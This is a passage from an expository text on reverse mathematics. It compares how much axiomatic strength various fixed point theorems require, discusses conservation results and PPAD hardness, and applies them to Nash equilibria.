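The chosen balls restrict only the first m coordinates, for some m ≥ n. If we cut every sequence off after m coordinates, g becomes a continuous map from an m-dimensional polytope to itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point x = g(x). The same average of the uncut sequences aᵢ extends x to a point x̄ of C. Whenever aᵢ has positive weight, x̄ lies in one of its balls, so f(x̄) is within ε of aᵢ in the first n coordinates. But x̄ is an average of these aᵢ, so f(x̄) is within ε of x̄, which contradicts the choice of ε.

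Shioji and Tanaka apply the theorem to differential equations. A solution of dy/dx = h(x, y) with y(0) = 0 is a function u with u(x) equal to the integral of h(t, u(t)) from 0 to x, so u is a fixed point of a map on functions. They code u by its values at the rationals q₀, q₁, q₂, … in an interval around 0. If |h| is at most M, the sequences with uᵢ = 0 when qᵢ = 0 and |uᵢ − uⱼ| ≤ M|qᵢ − qⱼ| form a compact convex subset of Rᴺ, and this map sends the subset to itself. WKL0 therefore proves that a solution exists, as Simpson had already shown without a fixed point theorem.

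### When the hypotheses contain the axiom

Shioji and Tanaka also point out that RCA0 already proves their theorem. If C contains two points, it contains the segment between them because it is convex. This segment is a copy of [0,1] and inherits the Heine-Borel property from C, so weak König's lemma follows and the proof above works. If C contains only one point, that point is fixed.

This does not make Schauder's theorem weaker than Brouwer's, because the assumption that C is compact already includes the axiom we were testing for. In the universe that contains only the computable sets, no segment has the Heine-Borel property, so the theorem applies only to single points there.

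Stating the theorem for a specific space can make the axiom necessary again. The statement "every continuous map from [0,1]ᴺ to itself has a fixed point" does not assume compactness, and it is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA0. The lemma implies that [0,1]ᴺ is compact, so the general theorem applies. Conversely, given a continuous map f from the square to itself, the map sending x to (f(x₀, x₁), 0, 0, …) has a fixed point, whose first two coordinates form a fixed point of f. This proves Brouwer's theorem for the square, which implies weak König's lemma.

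Another way is to use a weaker definition of "compact". Fernández-Duque, Shafer and colleagues (2023), in *Metric fixed point theory and partial impredicativity*, call a complete space compact if some sequence of points includes, for any given radius, the centres of finitely many balls of that radius that cover the space. RCA0 proves that [0,1] is compact in this sense. A theorem's strength can therefore depend on how a word in its hypotheses is defined.

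### Maps that assign sets

Suppose all drivers take the bridge if the forecast chance x of a jam is below 1/2, and all avoid it if x is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 they are indifferent, so any share of them may take it. The possible chances of a jam then form the correspondence F(x) = {1} for x < 1/2, F(1/2) = [0,1], and F(x) = {0} for x > 1/2. The only accurate forecast is 1/2.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a forecast, and the example shows why it requires a closed graph and convex values. The graph is the set of pairs (x, y) with y in F(x). It contains points (x, 1) with x approaching 1/2 from the left and points (x, 0) with x approaching 1/2 from the right, so if it is closed, F(1/2) must contain both 1 and 0. Convexity then means that F(1/2) also contains 1/2. If F(1/2) were only {0, 1}, no forecast would be accurate.

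Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions, and Irving Glicksberg proved a similar extension. In the version stated in *Inverse maximum theorems and some consequences* (2022), C is a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex space in which distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, and F is an upper semicontinuous correspondence from C to C with nonempty, closed, convex values. The conclusion is that some x in C belongs to F(x). Upper semicontinuity means that every open set containing F(x) also contains F(y) for all y close enough to x. Because C is compact and the values are closed, this is equivalent to F having a closed graph. If every F(x) is a single point, the theorem reduces to the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem. The correspondence argument for reflective oracles also comes from this theorem.

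### A general compactness scheme

Proofs of such theorems usually find better and better approximate solutions and then take a limit. For example, *Hartman-Stampacchia theorem, Gale-Nikaido-Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* (2026) obtains Kakutani's fixed point as a cluster point of the fixed points of approximating maps. Finding a cluster point of an arbitrary sequence requires the Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem, and therefore ACA0. But we only want some solution, which need not be a limit of the approximations we chose, and WKL0 is often enough to prove that one exists.

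Let K be [0,1]ⁿ or [0,1]ᴺ, and let S be a closed subset of K, coded by a list of excluded balls. WKL0 proves that if no finite number of these balls covers K, then S has a point. If S were empty, the whole list would cover K, and by the Heine-Borel property finitely many of the balls would cover K too.

The scheme is easiest to use with a sequence of closed sets S₀, S₁, S₂, …, each containing the next, whose excluded balls we can put in one list. Any finitely many balls from this list all lie outside some single Sₖ. So if every Sₖ is nonempty, no finite number of the balls covers K, and the sets Sₖ have a point in common.

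For the cube [0,1]ᴺ, this gives a shorter proof of Schauder's theorem. Let Sₙ be the set of points x for which x and f(x) agree in the first n coordinates. By Brouwer's theorem, the map that takes u in [0,1]ⁿ to the first n coordinates of f(u, 0, 0, …) has a fixed point, and if u is a fixed point, then (u, 0, 0, …) is in Sₙ. By the scheme, some x lies in every Sₙ, so x = f(x). For other convex sets C, which may not contain the sequences padded with zeros, Shioji and Tanaka's averaging replaces the padding.

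### Kakutani's theorem from weak König's lemma

The scheme also applies to Kakutani's theorem on [0,1]ⁿ if the graph of F is coded by a list of excluded balls. The derivation starts from Kakutani's own proof, which Hendtlass (2016) adapts to the cube in *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics*.

For each k, cut the cube into simplices, the n-dimensional counterparts of triangles, of diameter at most 2⁻ᵏ. At every vertex v choose a point of F(v), and extend this choice to a continuous map that is linear on each simplex. By Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point x. Let v₀, …, vₙ be the vertices of a simplex containing x, and y₀, …, yₙ the points chosen there. If x is the average of the vᵢ with weights tᵢ, then by linearity the value at x is the average of the yᵢ with the same weights, and since x is fixed,

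x = t₀y₀ + … + tₙyₙ, with every yᵢ in F(vᵢ) and every vᵢ within 2⁻ᵏ of x.

Hendtlass invokes weak König's lemma to assume that the fixed points for k = 1, 2, 3, … converge. Over RCA0 this step needs more than weak König's lemma, because extracting a convergent subsequence again requires the Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem. The scheme avoids this step. Let Sₖ be the set of all lists of x, the weights tᵢ, the points vᵢ and the points yᵢ satisfying the conditions displayed above. Each list is a point in a higher-dimensional cube. Sₖ contains Sₖ₊₁, is closed because the graph is closed, and is nonempty by the construction. By the scheme, some list lies in every Sₖ. In this list every vᵢ equals x, so every yᵢ is in F(x). Since x is an average of the yᵢ and F(x) is convex, x is in F(x).

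WKL0 can also choose points of F(v) for all the vertices at once. If no joint choice existed for the first j vertices, then by the Heine-Borel property finitely many excluded balls would be enough to rule one out. The statement that a joint choice exists is therefore Π⁰₁, and RCA0 proves induction for Π⁰₁ statements.

The reversal follows directly from treating a continuous map f as the correspondence F(x) = {f(x)}, since the code for f lets us list the balls that its graph avoids. Kakutani's theorem for the square therefore implies Brouwer's and so, with this coding, is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA0.

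Ky Fan's theorem on [0,1]ᴺ needs no more than this. For each n, let Fₙ(u) consist of the first n coordinates of every member of F(u, 0, 0, …). By Kakutani's theorem some u is in Fₙ(u), so the graph of F contains a pair (x, y) in which x and y agree in the first n coordinates. By the scheme, the graph also contains a pair (x, y) in which x and y agree in all coordinates, so x is in F(x).

### How the coding can raise the price

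Peng and Yamazaki (2017), in *Two kinds of fixed point theorems and reverse mathematics*, prove that a variant of Kakutani's theorem called KFP is equivalent over RCA0 to ACA0, which is stronger than WKL0. KFP therefore cannot be the same statement as the version derived above in WKL0. The most likely difference is how the correspondence is coded, because some natural codings raise the strength to ACA0.

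Suppose, for example, that F is given by a rule for deciding what counts as a member of F(x), and call its graph closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Work in RCA0 and assume that ACA0 fails. Fernández-Duque and colleagues note that ACA0 is equivalent to every strictly increasing sequence of rationals in [0,1] having a least upper bound, so there is such a sequence c₀ < c₁ < c₂ < … without one. Let F(x) be {1} if x is below some cₖ, and {0} otherwise.

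Every F(x) is a single point, so it is nonempty and convex. The graph contains all its limits, because F could only jump at a least upper bound of the cₖ, and there is none. A fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, but F(0) = {1} and F(1) = {0}, so F has no fixed point. This version of Kakutani's theorem therefore implies ACA0, even in one dimension. The example no longer works if the graph must be defined by a list of excluded balls, because the list would have to include a ball around (x, 1) for every x above all the cₖ, and no finite search can confirm that x is above all of them.

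Using distances may also require stronger axioms. A set is located if its distance from every point exists as a real number. Hendtlass finds it natural to require every F(x) to be located, but this excludes too many correspondences in constructive mathematics. In the example of the indifferent drivers, the distance from 0 to F(x) drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2, so no program can compute it from approximations to x. Hendtlass therefore defines a similar step correspondence by its graph, which consists of three line segments. Even for a single closed set, proving that the distance exists can require ACA0. For example, if the set is what remains after removing the intervals from 0 up to cₖ, its distance from 0 is the least upper bound of the cₖ.

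Peng and Yamazaki also study FBFP, a variant of the Fan-Browder theorem, and find it equivalent to weak König's lemma. The usual Fan-Browder theorem replaces the closed graph with the requirement that for each y, the set of points x with y in F(x) is open. These open sets cover the space, so finitely many of them, for points y₀, …, yₖ, already cover it. The averaging from Schauder's theorem then gives a point x that is an average of those yᵢ that belong to F(x), so x is in F(x) by convexity. This proof gives an exact fixed point without a further limit.

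### A different theorem with a similar name

The Markov-Kakutani theorem is about ordinary maps, not correspondences. A map T is affine if it preserves weighted averages, so that T(qx + (1 − q)y) = qT(x) + (1 − q)T(y) for all q between 0 and 1. The theorem states that if continuous affine maps T₀, T₁, T₂, … of a nonempty compact convex set C to itself commute with one another, then they have a common fixed point.

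The proof does not use Brouwer's theorem. For one map T, start from any point z and let x be the average of z, T(z), …, Tᵖ⁻¹(z). Applying T shifts this list by one place, so

T(x) − x = (Tᵖ(z) − z)/p,

which is small when p is large. For a quarter turn of the square, four points are enough, since their average is exactly the centre. For several commuting maps, one averages over all of them, and compactness turns the approximate common fixed points into an exact one.

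Shioji and Tanaka prove the theorem for Rᴺ in RCA0, but they again assume that C has the Heine-Borel property. They then use the theorem to prove the Hahn-Banach theorem, which extends linear functions from a subspace to a whole Banach space. For this they need WKL0 to show that the relevant sets are compact. For separable Banach spaces, the Hahn-Banach theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma.

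### Relatives that use distance or order

Banach's theorem concerns a contraction, a map f from a complete metric space to itself that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed L < 1. RCA0 proves that f has a fixed point if the space is separable, meaning that some sequence of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The proof starts with a point a₀ of this sequence and takes each aₙ₊₁ to be a point of the sequence within 2⁻ⁿ of f(aₙ). The distances between successive aₙ shrink at a known rate, so RCA0 proves that the aₙ have a limit, which is the fixed point.

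Caristi's theorem drops continuity. It assumes that some function V with values of at least 0 satisfies

d(x, f(x)) ≤ V(x) − V(f(x)) for all x,

where d is the distance. We can think of V as a budget from which every step of f pays for the distance it covers. V must be lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a limit is never above the lower limit of its values along the way. Contractions are a special case, with V(x) = d(x, f(x))/(1 − L). In general, however, the budget may run down arbitrarily slowly. When f is continuous, repeated application of f still leads to a fixed point, but without a known rate of convergence the proof needs ACA0.

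Fernández-Duque and colleagues show how the strength of Caristi's theorem varies with its hypotheses. If the space is compact and V is continuous, the theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma (WKL0). If f can be any Baire function, one built from continuous functions by repeated limits, the theorem is equivalent to TLPP0. This system lies strictly between ATR0, which allows one to repeat arithmetical comprehension along any well-ordering, and Π¹₁-CA0, which has comprehension for formulas that begin with "for all sets X" and otherwise quantify only over numbers. If the space is compact, f is continuous and V is arbitrary, the theorem's exact strength is unknown but lies between WKL0 and ACA0.

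The Knaster-Tarski theorem uses neither distance nor continuity. Let Γ map sets of natural numbers to sets of natural numbers, and suppose it is monotone, meaning that Γ(X) ⊆ Γ(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y. Then Γ has a least fixed point, which consists of the numbers that belong to every set X with Γ(X) ⊆ X. This definition refers to all sets, including the one it defines. Suzuki and Yokoyama (2024), in *Searching problems above arithmetical transfinite recursion*, report that for operators defined by arithmetical formulas, the theorem is equivalent to Π¹₁-CA0. The statement that some fixed point exists, not necessarily the least, is equivalent to the weaker system ATR0 for a somewhat wider class of monotone operators, called Δ¹₁.

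| Theorem | Version | Strength over RCA0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banach | Contractions of complete separable spaces | Provable in RCA0 | Derivation above |
| Markov-Kakutani | Commuting affine maps, C assumed Heine-Borel compact | Provable in RCA0 | Shioji and Tanaka |
| Tychonoff-Schauder | C assumed Heine-Borel compact | Provable in RCA0 | Shioji and Tanaka |
| Tychonoff-Schauder | The cube [0,1]ᴺ | WKL0 | Derivation above |
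| Fan-Browder | FBFP | WKL0 | Peng and Yamazaki |
| Kakutani | Graph coded by excluded balls | WKL0 | Derivation above |
| Kakutani | KFP | ACA0 | Peng and Yamazaki |
| Caristi | Compact space, continuous V | WKL0 | Fernández-Duque and colleagues |
| Caristi | Continuous f and V, any complete separable space | ACA0 | Peng and Yamazaki |
| Caristi | Any Baire function f | TLPP0 | Fernández-Duque and colleagues |
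| Knaster-Tarski | Some fixed point, monotone Δ¹₁ operators | ATR0 | Suzuki and Yokoyama |
| Knaster-Tarski | Least fixed point, arithmetical operators | Π¹₁-CA0 | Suzuki and Yokoyama |

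## What does a proof in weak arithmetic guarantee?

A theory T is conservative over a weaker theory S for a class of statements if S proves every statement of that class that T proves. WKL0 is conservative over RCA0 for all statements about numbers, even though weak König's lemma asserts the existence of paths that no program can compute. A proof that uses an uncomputable fixed point can therefore still yield an algorithm, although the algorithm may be far too slow to use.

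### Three conservation theorems

Leo Harrington showed that RCA0 proves every Π¹₁ statement that WKL0 proves. A Π¹₁ statement has the form "for every set X, φ(X)", where φ quantifies only over numbers. Every statement purely about numbers is of this kind, since φ need not mention X.

Harvey Friedman showed that PRA proves every Π⁰₂ statement that WKL0 proves. A Π⁰₂ statement has the form "for every m there is an n such that θ(m, n)", where a program can check θ. According to Ferreira and Ferreira, in *Harrington's Conservation Theorem Redone*, Friedman's theorem came before Harrington's, and Charles Parsons had already proved the same result for RCA0. Friedman's theorem therefore also follows from Harrington's and Parsons's theorems together.

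Simpson and Rick Smith proved a similar theorem for a weaker base system, RCA0*, which has induction only for properties whose quantifiers are all bounded, plus an axiom that 2ⁿ exists for every n. Belanger (2022), in *Conservation theorems for the Cohesiveness Principle*, gives a short proof that adding weak König's lemma to RCA0* yields no new Π¹₁ theorems. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, point out that RCA0* is conservative over EFA for Π⁰₂ statements, so any Π⁰₂ statement provable in RCA0* with weak König's lemma is already provable in EFA.

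### Why a new path creates no new facts about numbers

A model of RCA0 is a collection of numbers and a collection of sets of those numbers that together satisfy its axioms. Some models include infinite numbers, which are greater than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that RCA0 does not prove is false in some countable model of RCA0.

If RCA0 does not prove "for every set X, φ(X)", then some countable model M of RCA0 contains a set A for which φ(A) is false. Harrington added paths to M until weak König's lemma was true, without adding any numbers. Since φ(A) quantifies only over numbers, adding sets does not change whether it is true. The statement is still false in the enlarged model, so WKL0 does not prove it.

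A badly chosen path can make induction fail. If M has infinite numbers, we can pick positions p₀ < p₁ < p₂ < …, one for each ordinary number, that eventually pass every number in M. The 0-1 sequence P with 1s at exactly these positions is a path through the tree of all 0-1 sequences. The property "P contains at least x ones" is true of 0, and true of x + 1 whenever it is true of x, but it is false for every infinite x.

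A small change to Belanger's construction for RCA0* produces paths that preserve the induction of RCA0. Let T be an infinite tree in M. We list all the properties ψ for which induction has to hold, where ψ(x) means that some finite part of the path confirms a checkable condition on x. We then work through the list, shrinking T as we go. For each ψ, let Uₓ be the set of sequences in T that do not yet confirm ψ(x).

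- If every Uₓ is finite, leave T as it is. For each x, all sufficiently long sequences in T confirm ψ(x), so ψ(x) will be true of every x.
- If some Uₓ is infinite, take the least such x and replace T by Uₓ. Now ψ(x) will be false. But ψ(y) will be true for every y < x, because U_y is finite.

Either ψ holds for every number or there is a first number at which it fails, so ψ cannot violate induction. The list includes the property "entry n is 1" for every n, so the trees shrink to a single path. We add this path to M, along with everything computable from it and the sets already in M, and repeat the process for the other infinite trees, including those added during the process.

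The least x exists because "Uₓ is infinite" is a Π⁰₁ property, and RCA0 has enough induction to find the least number with such a property. Uₓ is infinite exactly when, for every length k, at least one of the finitely many 0-1 sequences of length k belongs to Uₓ. This argument would fail if a sequence could have infinitely many one-step extensions. In RCA0* there may be no least x, so Belanger takes any x for which Uₓ is infinite, which preserves that system's weaker induction.

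Ferreira and Ferreira prove Harrington's theorem without models. They restate weak König's lemma as a rule that if every set X has a number x with some checkable property, then a single bound on x works for all X. They then put the given proof into a normal form and remove the uses of this rule one at a time.

### Bounds for approximate fixed points

Let f be a particular computable map of the cube that comes with a modulus of uniform continuity. The statement "for every k there is a rational point that f moves by less than 2⁻ᵏ" is Π⁰₂. We can prove it in WKL0 by taking an exact fixed point and a rational point close to it. By Friedman's theorem, PRA also proves the statement, without using the exact fixed point, and we can extract from the PRA proof a primitive recursive program that computes such a rational point from k. If the original proof needs only RCA0* and weak König's lemma, the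 running time is at most a fixed number of nested exponentials in k.

For many maps one can see the algorithm directly. Suppose |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. In a grid with spacing δ, some grid point lies within δ/2 of an exact fixed point, and f moves that grid point by at most (L + 1)δ/2. Checking every point of a grid with spacing 2ε/(L + 1) is therefore certain to find a point that f moves by at most ε. But for 100 forecasts with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the grid has 101¹⁰⁰ points, more than 10²⁰⁰.

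### Exact solutions and rules for choosing them

Brouwer's theorem itself has the form "for every set there is a set" because maps and points are both coded as sets. The three conservation theorems do not cover statements of this form, and Baigger's map shows that there may be no computable fixed point.

A proof in WKL0 guarantees more if the solution is unique. *More conservativity for weak König's lemma* (Freund and Uftring, 2024) describes a theorem of Simpson, Tanaka and Yamazaki for statements of the form "for every X there is exactly one Y such that φ(X, Y)", where φ quantifies over numbers only. If WKL0 proves such a statement, so does RCA0, and Y is then computable from X. The paper extends this to isolated solutions, meaning that some finite part of Y distinguishes it from every other solution. Baigger's map has no isolated fixed points, since its fixed points fill whole lines.

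These theorems apply to a family of maps only if the maps can be described without quantifying over real numbers, for example by their values at rational points and a modulus. The condition "f is defined at every point of [0,1]" quantifies over real numbers and can hide a use of compactness. For example, RCA0 does not prove that every continuous function on [0,1] is bounded, even though asking for the least bound would make it unique. Similarly, Diener (2020), in *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, reports that in mathematics without excluded middle, existence theorems equivalent to weak König's lemma often become constructive if one assumes that there is at most one solution.

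Even a proof in RCA0 may not provide a rule for choosing among several solutions, as the plateau maps from the section on Brouwer's theorem show. Fujiwara (2015), in *Intuitionistic and uniform provability in reverse mathematics*, describes how to detect this problem within reverse mathematics. RCA0 proves the intermediate value theorem for one function at a time. But the statement that every infinite sequence of such functions has a corresponding sequence of zeros is equivalent to weak König's lemma, because finding the zeros would require deciding for all the functions at once which case of the proof applies. Fujiwara also proves that an existence theorem in a broad class has a proof without excluded middle exactly when RCA0 with full induction proves that a single procedure handles every input.

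### Why approximate fixed points may take too long to find

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Here the input is a circuit that computes f, together with the number k of binary digits of precision we want. The grid search is not feasible in this sense, because each extra digit doubles the number of grid points along every axis.

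The proof of Sperner's lemma gives a different way to search. No small triangle has more than two doors, so we can enter through an outer door and walk from triangle to triangle until we reach one with all three labels or leave through another outer door. Each step is quick to compute. But with k digits of precision there are roughly 4ᵏ triangles, and the walk may visit a large share of them.

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD, which captures this kind of search. Its central problem, End of the Line, takes as input two circuits, "next" and "previous", that each map k-bit strings to k-bit strings. We draw an arrow from u to v if next(u) = v and previous(v) = u. Every string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and cycles. The all-zero string is the start of a line, and the task is to find any other string where a line starts or ends.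 One must exist because the line from the all-zero string has to end somewhere among the 2ᵏ strings.

A search problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into End of the Line, and translate the answers back, in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is complete if every other problem in the class translates into it the same way. Papadimitriou proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is complete in three dimensions, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later proved the same for two dimensions.

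The same holds for Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, and no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Chen and Deng proved in the same year that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players.

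A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give one for all of them. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and nobody has proved that none exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because solutions to problems in PPAD are easy to check. Some algorithms learn about f only by evaluating it at chosen points. For these, Chen and Deng showed in 2005 that the number of evaluations needed in a fixed dimension d ≥ 2 grows like (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ for maps with a fixed bound on how fast they vary. In the square, each additional decimal digit therefore requires about ten times as many evaluations.

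### What a proof in bounded arithmetic would give

A proof in a still weaker theory would guarantee a feasible algorithm. In the 1980s Samuel Buss introduced theories of bounded arithmetic, among them S¹₂. Its basic operations can lengthen a number only polynomially, so S¹₂ does not prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n. Its induction axiom moves by halving:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(⌊x/2⌋) → φ(x))) → ∀x φ(x).

Here φ(x) is the statement that some y below a stated limit passes a polynomial-time test. By Buss's witnessing theorem, if S¹₂ proves that for every x there is a y satisfying θ(x, y), where θ is a polynomial-time test, then some polynomial-time program computes such a y from x.

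To prove the theorem, one first puts the arithmetic proof into a normal form in which every formula has the same simple shape as φ. One then builds a program for each line, in order, that converts witnesses for the line's assumptions into a witness for one of its conclusions. The critical case is induction, where the program gets from a witness for φ(0) to a witness for φ(x) by applying the induction step once for each binary digit of x. With ordinary induction it would need x steps, which is exponential in the number of digits. The limit on y keeps the intermediate witnesses short, so the whole program runs in polynomial time.

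The witnessing theorem applies to the statement "Every instance of End of the Line has a solution." If S¹₂ proved it, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm, including the problem of finding approximate fixed points. Anyone who believes that some problem in PPAD has no such algorithm should therefore also believe that S¹₂ does not prove the statement. EFA does prove it, because in EFA one can code the entire graph on 2ᵏ strings as a single number and count its arrows. S¹₂ does not guarantee that a number of that length exists.

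These problems are hard because of the finite counting in Sperner's lemma, not because of compactness. Fernandes, Ferreira and Ferreira (2013) review systems of analysis tied to polynomial-time computation, and Ferreira and Oliva give effective conservation results for weak König's lemma over such systems. When formulated carefully, weak König's lemma adds no new algorithms there either. Ordinary reverse mathematics does not measure the difficulty of the counting because RCA0 already proves Sperner's lemma. But reverse mathematics can also use a feasible base theory. Chen, Li and Oliveira work over PV₁, a theory of polynomial-time functions, and show that several lower bounds in complexity theory are equivalent to versions of the pigeonhole principle.

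Some analysis can be done with even weaker assumptions. Robinson's Q has only basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, and no induction. In their work on interpretability in Q, Fernando Ferreira and Gilda Ferreira discuss how to interpret a polynomial-time theory of analysis in it. An interpretation translates the theory's statements so that Q proves the translation of every axiom. The translation restricts "number" to a definable part of Q's numbers that is better behaved than the whole. So if Q is consistent, the theory of analysis is too. The theory proves the intermediate value theorem, and hence Brouwer's theorem for [0,1]. But Q does not interpret EFA, so we cannot use EFA to transfer the counting proof of Sperner's lemma to Q.

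### How much longer the proofs become

A conservation theorem guarantees that a proof in the weaker theory exists, but that proof could be much longer. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues observe that in the prominent cases, the length either grows at most polynomially or can grow like a tower of exponentials (a tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits).

Removing weak König's lemma from a proof lengthens it at most polynomially. Petr Hájek showed how to define a suitable path by a formula, so that statements about the formula can replace statements about the path. Jeremy Avigad formalised Harrington's argument inside RCA0 by translating each statement φ into the statement that some stage of the construction guarantees φ. This translation turns a proof in WKL0 into a proof in RCA0 step by step. *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (2025) proves a similar polynomial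 bound over RCA0*, even with a further combinatorial axiom added to weak König's lemma.

Translating a proof from RCA0 to PRA can lengthen it far more. RCA0 proves the same statements about numbers as IΣ₁, a theory with induction for Σ⁰₁ properties of numbers, and rewriting an RCA0 proof in IΣ₁ lengthens it at most polynomially. But Caldon and Ignjatović (2005), in *On mathematical instrumentalism*, show that some proofs in IΣ₁ grow by more than any fixed number of exponentials when rewritten in PRA. Zach, in *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*, traces the result to Ignjatović's 1990 doctoral thesis. So even if WKL0 has a short proof that an algorithm always halts, every proof of this in PRA may be too long to write down.

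The effect on proof length also depends on the base system. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. For statements somewhat more general than Π⁰₂, Kołodziejczyk and colleagues find that the theorem shortens proofs at most polynomially over RCA0, but by a tower of exponentials over RCA0*. In *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026) split the theorem into two parts and show that only one causes the large difference.

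### A partial success for Hilbert's programme?

In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to justify the use of infinite sets by finitistic reasoning, which deals only with finite objects such as numerals and strings of symbols. He planned to write infinitistic mathematics as a formal system and prove finitistically that the system is consistent. Every theorem of the form "all numbers n pass this check" would then be finitistically true. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a consistency proof for mathematics as a whole.

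*Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson, 1988) argues that much of the plan succeeded anyway. Simpson accepts William Tait's view that PRA captures finitistic reasoning. On that view, Friedman's theorem implies that every Π⁰₂ consequence of WKL0 is finitistically true, even if its proof uses infinite objects. For example, if a number theorist proves a Π⁰₂ theorem by contour integration, a technique from complex analysis that works in WKL0, then PRA proves the theorem too. Simpson estimates that at least 85 percent of existing mathematics fits into WKL0 or other systems that are conservative over PRA in the same way.

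For this argument, the conservation theorem itself should have a finitistic proof. Wilfried Sieg provided one by finding a procedure that turns proofs in WKL0 into proofs in PRA, and PRA proves that the procedure works. Extensions of Harrington's theorem may not meet this condition. *Lévy-Montague reflection is $\Pi^1_1$-conservative over $\mathsf{WKL}_0$* (2026) adds a reflection principle to WKL0 and shows that the resulting theory is still Π¹₁-conservative over RCA0, but its proof assumes, beyond PRA, that full second-order arithmetic proves no false Π⁰₂ statements.

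Simpson also replies to several objections. One is that Hilbert wanted to justify infinitistic mathematics all at once, whereas the work in WKL0 proceeds one theorem at a time. Simpson concedes that this is less sweeping than Hilbert's plan, but answers that whole branches of mathematics follow routinely from a few key theorems. Another objection is that WKL0 is an arbitrary system. Simpson replies that its main axiom is equivalent to many central theorems. A third is that the reduction does not make infinitistic proofs more reliable. Simpson grants that it adds no confidence in their formal correctness, and claims only that it shows that their finitistic conclusions are true of the real world.

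For fixed points, this defence covers the claim that f has approximate fixed points of every precision, but not the claim that f has an exact one, which has no finitistic meaning. Someone who regards exact fixed points as a convenient tool can accept this, but the defence gives someone who doubts that they exist no new reason to believe in them.

The length of proofs in PRA creates a further difficulty that Simpson's replies do not address. Suppose a finitist has a short proof in WKL0 of some Π⁰₂ statement. Sieg's procedure would produce a proof in PRA, but that proof may be too long to write out. To accept the statement without seeing the PRA proof, the finitist has to assume that everything PRA proves is true, and PRA does not prove this about itself.

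## Which axioms does the existence of game equilibria need?

John Nash used Kakutani's and Brouwer's theorems to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium. His result needs weaker axioms than either of those theorems. RCA0 is enough for games of any fixed size, because the equilibrium condition involves only finitely many polynomials. Weak König's lemma becomes necessary again when a player has infinitely many actions, and some games that go on indefinitely need a much stronger system.

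### Nash's theorem and its two proofs

In a finite game, each player i has a finite list of actions and a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a real number to every combination of the players' actions. A mixed strategy gives each of a player's actions a probability, and a profile x consists of one mixed strategy for each player. The players choose independently, so the expected payoff uᵢ(x) is a polynomial in the probabilities. Let uᵢ(a, x) be the expected payoff of player i after switching to action a while the others keep to x. The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if

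uᵢ(a, x) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every player i and every action a of player i.

For example, suppose two drivers each choose between a bridge and a ferry. The ferry always gives a payoff of 2. The bridge gives 3 to a driver who takes it alone, but 1 to each driver if both take it. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver takes the bridge and the other takes the ferry. In the third, each driver takes the bridge with probability 1/2, so the bridge's expected payoff is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the ferry's.

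Nash's 1950 proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the correspondence F that takes a strategy profile x to the set of profiles in which every player's strategy is a best response to x. Each F(x) is convex because a mixture of best responses is a best response. Finitely many non-strict polynomial inequalities define the graph of F, so the graph is closed and a program can list the balls disjoint from it. The version of Kakutani's theorem provable in WKL0 therefore applies and gives an x in F(x), which is an equilibrium.

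In 1951 Nash replaced the correspondence with a continuous map. Let gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, x) − uᵢ(x)) be what player i would gain by switching to a. The map changes the probability xᵢ(a) of each action to

(xᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + the sum of gᵢ(b) over all actions b of player i).

If both drivers are certain to take the bridge, each would gain 1 by switching to the ferry, so the map lowers each driver's probability of taking the bridge from 1 to 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

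An equilibrium is a fixed point because all the gains are 0. Conversely, let x be a fixed point. Since uᵢ(x) is an average of the payoffs of the actions that player i uses, at least one of these actions, a, has a payoff no greater than the average, so gᵢ(a) = 0. The map then divides xᵢ(a) by 1 plus the sum of player i's gains. Since it leaves xᵢ(a) unchanged, the sum is 0 and player i has nothing to gain by changing strategy. WKL0 proves Brouwer's theorem, so it also proves Nash's, as Peng (2017) points out in *Logical Investigations of Various Games*.

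### Why RCA0 is enough for finite games

A game with three players and two actions each has 24 payoffs, and a profile consists of three probabilities. Nash's theorem for games of this size states that for any 24 real numbers there are three real numbers that satisfy twelve polynomial inequalities. Six of these keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, and the other six rule out profitable switches. The statement involves only real numbers, addition, multiplication and order, not sets or continuous maps.

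Alfred Tarski showed that the axioms of real closed fields prove or refute every sentence of this kind. A real closed field is an ordered field in which every positive element has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The axioms are true of the real numbers, so they cannot refute Nash's theorem for three players with two actions each, and must therefore prove it. We use Brouwer's theorem only to learn that this proof exists, and the proof does not mention continuous maps.

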